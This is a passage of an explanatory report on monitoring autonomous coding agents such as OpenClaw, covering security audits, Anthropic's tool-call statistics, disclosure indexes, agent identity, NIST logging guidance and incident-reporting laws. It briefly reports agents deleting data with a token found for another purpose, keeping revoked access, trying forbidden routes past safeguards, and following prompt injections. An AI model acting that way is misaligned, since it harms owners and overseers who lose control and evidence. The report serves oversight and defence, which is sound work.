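In March 2026 China restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and energy use. At the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses built around it. A month earlier, thousands of people had attended a training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. A city may want to attract the new industry while keeping the agent off its own office computers.

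Microsoft's security team advised against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work computer, Penligent reports, and the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared the agent to a virus in February. But by May Microsoft was testing its own version, ClawPilot, internally. Thoughtworks restricted OpenClaw on the systems it manages, but doubts that such a restriction can last if these agents prove as productive as supporters claim.

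Other developers have built versions designed around isolation. NanoClaw runs agents in containers, and Nvidia's NemoClaw puts them in a sandbox with narrow permissions. Feig also recommends Docker Sandboxes, which use small virtual machines. These tools limit how much of the computer an agent can damage, but the agent can still misuse the accounts its owner connects. Andrew's agent, for example, needed only the gym's booking system to cause trouble.

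### The case for openness

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because anyone could inspect it. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security reports. It published 535 of them, almost five a day, and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. He also credits help from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Tencent and OpenAI, which now have an interest in OpenClaw being secure.

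These figures are good evidence that people found and reported many real flaws, but weaker evidence that the software is now safe. The project decides which reports are valid using its own definition of acceptable behaviour, so it counts a report that a plugin can run any code as invalid. Steinberger attributes a recent fall in reports to better security, but waning interest in OpenClaw could have contributed.

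Trail of Bits, an outside security firm, audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own account. Some of the flaws let a running agent keep access that its owner had already revoked. By version 2.0, OpenClaw had fixed everything that required action. OpenAI, which supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger, ran the programme behind the audit.

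The other argument is that people should own the software that handles their private lives. An OpenClaw owner can choose the model, keep the files at home and continue using the agent if a company changes its prices or rules. A vendor's agent offers less of that independence. But the owner also has to do the work that a vendor's security staff would otherwise do, and OpenClaw's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, told Infosecurity Magazine that no set-up is perfectly secure.

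Many owners are not equipped for that work. A project maintainer known as Shadow warned early in 2026 that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Version 2.0 lets newcomers finish the set-up by chatting with the agent.

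## What can be monitored now

An outsider who wants to know how background agents behave has to combine records from several parties. If the stationer's repository in the earlier example were public, anyone could read the bug report, the agent's commits, the pull request and the reviewer's comments. GitHub would hold the session log, and the company that runs the model would hold its inputs and outputs. Only the shop would know whether customers later complained about their invoices, and labour statistics would show at most how many people it employs. Most businesses keep their code private, so outsiders see only what the business or its vendor chooses to publish.

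Even the model's provider has an incomplete record. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link separate API requests into one agent's session. Each request includes the conversation so far, so Anthropic can see what led up to a particular action. But a run with 200 tool calls may arrive as about 200 separate requests, so often only the customer who built the agent can count its runs.

### Anthropic's estimates for single actions

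Anthropic therefore assessed API use one tool call at a time. A human appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the 998,481 calls in the sample described earlier. Claude also judged that 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and that 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The last figure amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. If these were spread evenly, a run of 200 calls would contain 1.6 of them on average. They are surely not spread evenly, since much of a coding run consists of reading and editing files, but a small share of calls can still affect a large share of runs. The three percentages also don't show how many irreversible actions happened without a human involved, which matters most for background work.

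Claude also scored the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Routine checks on whether a system was running averaged 1.1 and 8.0. Planting code that steals API keys averaged 6.0 and 8.0, but Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Because Anthropic can't reliably tell tests from real attacks, a rise in high-risk actions could mean that more companies are testing their defences.

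### What developers disclose

Outsiders can also examine what developers publish about their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as sandboxing, test results and known incidents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

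The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Twelve agents offered users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a limit. Twenty had a documented way to be paused or stopped. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

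The best-known coding agents did better than most systems in the index. Claude Code was the only system with information in all eight safety categories, and Codex was one of three products with documented third-party testing. The index leaves out tools that only write code, including GitHub Copilot.

Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies had published but did not test the agents, so full disclosure does not prove that an agent is safe. Security researchers broke into Claude Code several times in 2026. Outsiders can still check the specific claims a company discloses, such as which files a sandbox is supposed to protect.

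### Eight indicators

In the table below, "public series" means figures that someone publishes repeatedly. A single study can provide a starting point but cannot show a trend.

| Indicator | Public series and publisher | How it can mislead | Change that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of unattended runs | None for background runs. Anthropic and Baumann and colleagues have studied turns in mostly interactive use | Faster models shorten runs, and harder tasks lengthen them | Longer runs on comparable tasks, with less checking afterwards |
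| Share of actions with a human involved | None. One sample from Anthropic | Claude sometimes recorded a human where there was none | A fall among high-risk actions |
| Share of irreversible actions | None. The same sample | It mixes tests with real use and counts calls instead of runs | More runs with an irreversible action that nobody approved |
| Incidents per million runs | None. Vendors and customers hold the run counts | Better reporting looks like more incidents | A higher rate of serious incidents under unchanged reporting rules |
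| Reverted changes | None. Kraishan's study covers 2025, and GitHub's public data allow updates | Unlabelled agent work counts as human, and quiet rewrites don't count | A rise in agents' rate relative to people's in the same projects |
| Time to first human review | None. Researchers can calculate it from GitHub's data | A short wait may end in a careless approval | Longer waits together with fewer written comments |
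| Safety disclosure | Yes. The AI Agent Index, for 2024 and 2025 | Its criteria changed between editions, and documents don't prove that safeguards work | More independent tests of complete agents |
| Junior hiring | Yes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their payroll study | Remote work also affects hiring, and the data don't record which firms use agents | A fall at firms that start delegating, without a similar fall at comparable firms |

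Incidents per million runs would be the most useful of the missing data series. Suppose a vendor reports five serious incidents in a million runs one quarter and 12 in four million runs the next. The number of incidents has more than doubled, but the rate has fallen from five to three per million.

The rate would be meaningful only if the vendor defined "run" and "serious incident" and kept both definitions fixed. Otherwise, the vendor could lower the rate without preventing any incidents, for example by counting each subagent as a separate run.

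### Labels on agents' code

Researchers can track how often agents' code is reverted and how long its review takes only if they know which code agents wrote. The marks that AIDev relies on to identify this code are inconsistent and easy to delete. A more useful label would name the tool, the model version and the person who requested the work, in a standard format that the harness adds automatically. If a model version later proved faulty, a project could then find every change made with it.

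A plain text label would still be easy to forge. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent uses a stronger label for web traffic by signing each request, and the receiving site can check the signature against a published key. It was the only agent in the index that did this, while six others presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Coding tools could sign commits in a similar way, which would prove that a signed change came from the agent. Unsigned code could still be an agent's work, since a developer can copy it into a new commit.

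### Separate identities for agents

Commit labels don't cover what an agent does outside the repository, such as changing a database or reading email. The usual record of those actions is an access log, which lists the account behind each one. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns in a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that an agent using a person's credentials looks exactly like that person in every such log. Investigators therefore can't establish whether the person or the agent took an unauthorised action.

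NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, describes the same problem for agents that developers run under their own user accounts. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The log of the stationer's database could then record that an agent changed a price and which developer had authorised it.

A separate identity would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, because the agent found a token that its owner had created for another purpose. Ordinary tokens work for anyone who holds them. NIST points to proof of possession, which ties a token to a secret key that the rightful user holds. The token would then have been useless unless the agent could also use the key. Short expiry times and narrow permissions would limit the damage further.

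NIST has been working on standards for identifying AI agents and controlling their access since February, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a demonstration project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They listed software development as a possible use, and the proposal received more than 600 responses. In October NIST published ten principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

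NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with working examples. The February proposal limits the first stage to agents inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The first stage would help a company that runs its own coding agents, but not a website dealing with a stranger's OpenClaw agent.

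### Keeping a log of actions

An identity links an action to an agent, but explaining the action requires a record of the steps that led to it. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving agents. The agencies refer to AI as "super intelligence", as a September executive order requires of federal agencies.

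According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that let investigators reconstruct an agent's tool calls and written reasoning. Organisations should also keep records of the actions that a safeguard rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. These records can show, for example, that an agent tried five forbidden routes before it found one that worked. The agent should have no access to the logs or the monitoring system.

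NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the operator's limits. This excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's prompt injection, because the agent is acting on an instruction. A public count of control incidents would therefore omit attacks like Friendly Fire. Investigators need to know what the agent had read to tell which kind of incident occurred, so the log has to include the results of tool calls as well as the commands.

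Investigators need logs because they can't count on rerunning an agent to show what happened. Participants at a NIST workshop in May said incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that ordinary network monitoring may miss a prompt injection. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says NIST intends to revise its general guidance on incident response and is considering changes to its guidance on logs.

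### Which legal duties reach coding agents

The main AI safety laws in the United States impose duties on companies that develop the most powerful models. They mostly don't apply to businesses that use coding agents.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Main reporting or audit duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
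| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent compliance audits |
| EU AI Act | Model duties since August 2025, high-risk duties postponed | Report serious incidents involving the most powerful models without undue delay |

The details of the three American laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically make a business a covered developer. The stationer would have no duty to report what its agent did. A start-up that builds a coding agent on another company's model is probably not covered either, unless it trains a qualifying model itself.

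New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This is relevant to agents because the most serious incidents of 2026 began inside AI companies. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

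Most accidents with coding agents would fall far below the thresholds in New York's AI safety law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over a billion dollars in property damage. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A deleted company database would not normally qualify. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law, so they won't provide a public record of incidents over time. Members of the public can report suspected incidents, but only if they learn of them.

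In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess major risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act also requires businesses that use AI for listed high-risk purposes, such as selecting job applicants, to keep the system's logs for at least six months. This rule would be useful for coding agents, but routine bug fixing is not on the list, and an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 at the earliest.

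Ordinary data-protection rules can also require a company to disclose a leak that its agent caused. But the notice may not mention the agent, so a researcher collecting such notices could miss the case.

### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storing text logs is cheap. At roughly four characters per token, a conversation of 200,000 tokens takes less than a megabyte, and a million such runs would fit on one large disk. The agencies' guidance for AI developers also covers copies of models and test environments, which take far more space. For an ordinary business, the larger cost is probably the staff needed to protect the logs and investigate problems. A small business could rely on its vendor for this, but then the vendor would control the evidence about its own product.

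Privacy is a harder problem because a complete log contains everything the agent read, which for the stationer could include customers' names and orders. NIST also warns that people often leave access keys unprotected in logs, so a stolen log could lead to another break-in. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the agencies' recommendations with their privacy duties before an incident. A company could delete the contents of files and messages after a few weeks and keep only the list of actions. That protects customers, but it may delete the hidden instruction that explains why the agent misbehaved.

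Transcripts can also reveal unreleased products, source code and how a company's agents work, so companies have good reason to keep them confidential. But this is a weak reason to withhold all figures. Publishing a rate, such as three serious incidents per million runs, would not reveal how many runs a vendor sells. An independent auditor could check the calculation without publishing the logs.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily improving safety, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but NIST independently warns of approval fatigue. The objection doesn't apply to requirements to keep logs or publish incident rates, which wouldn't interrupt an agent's work.
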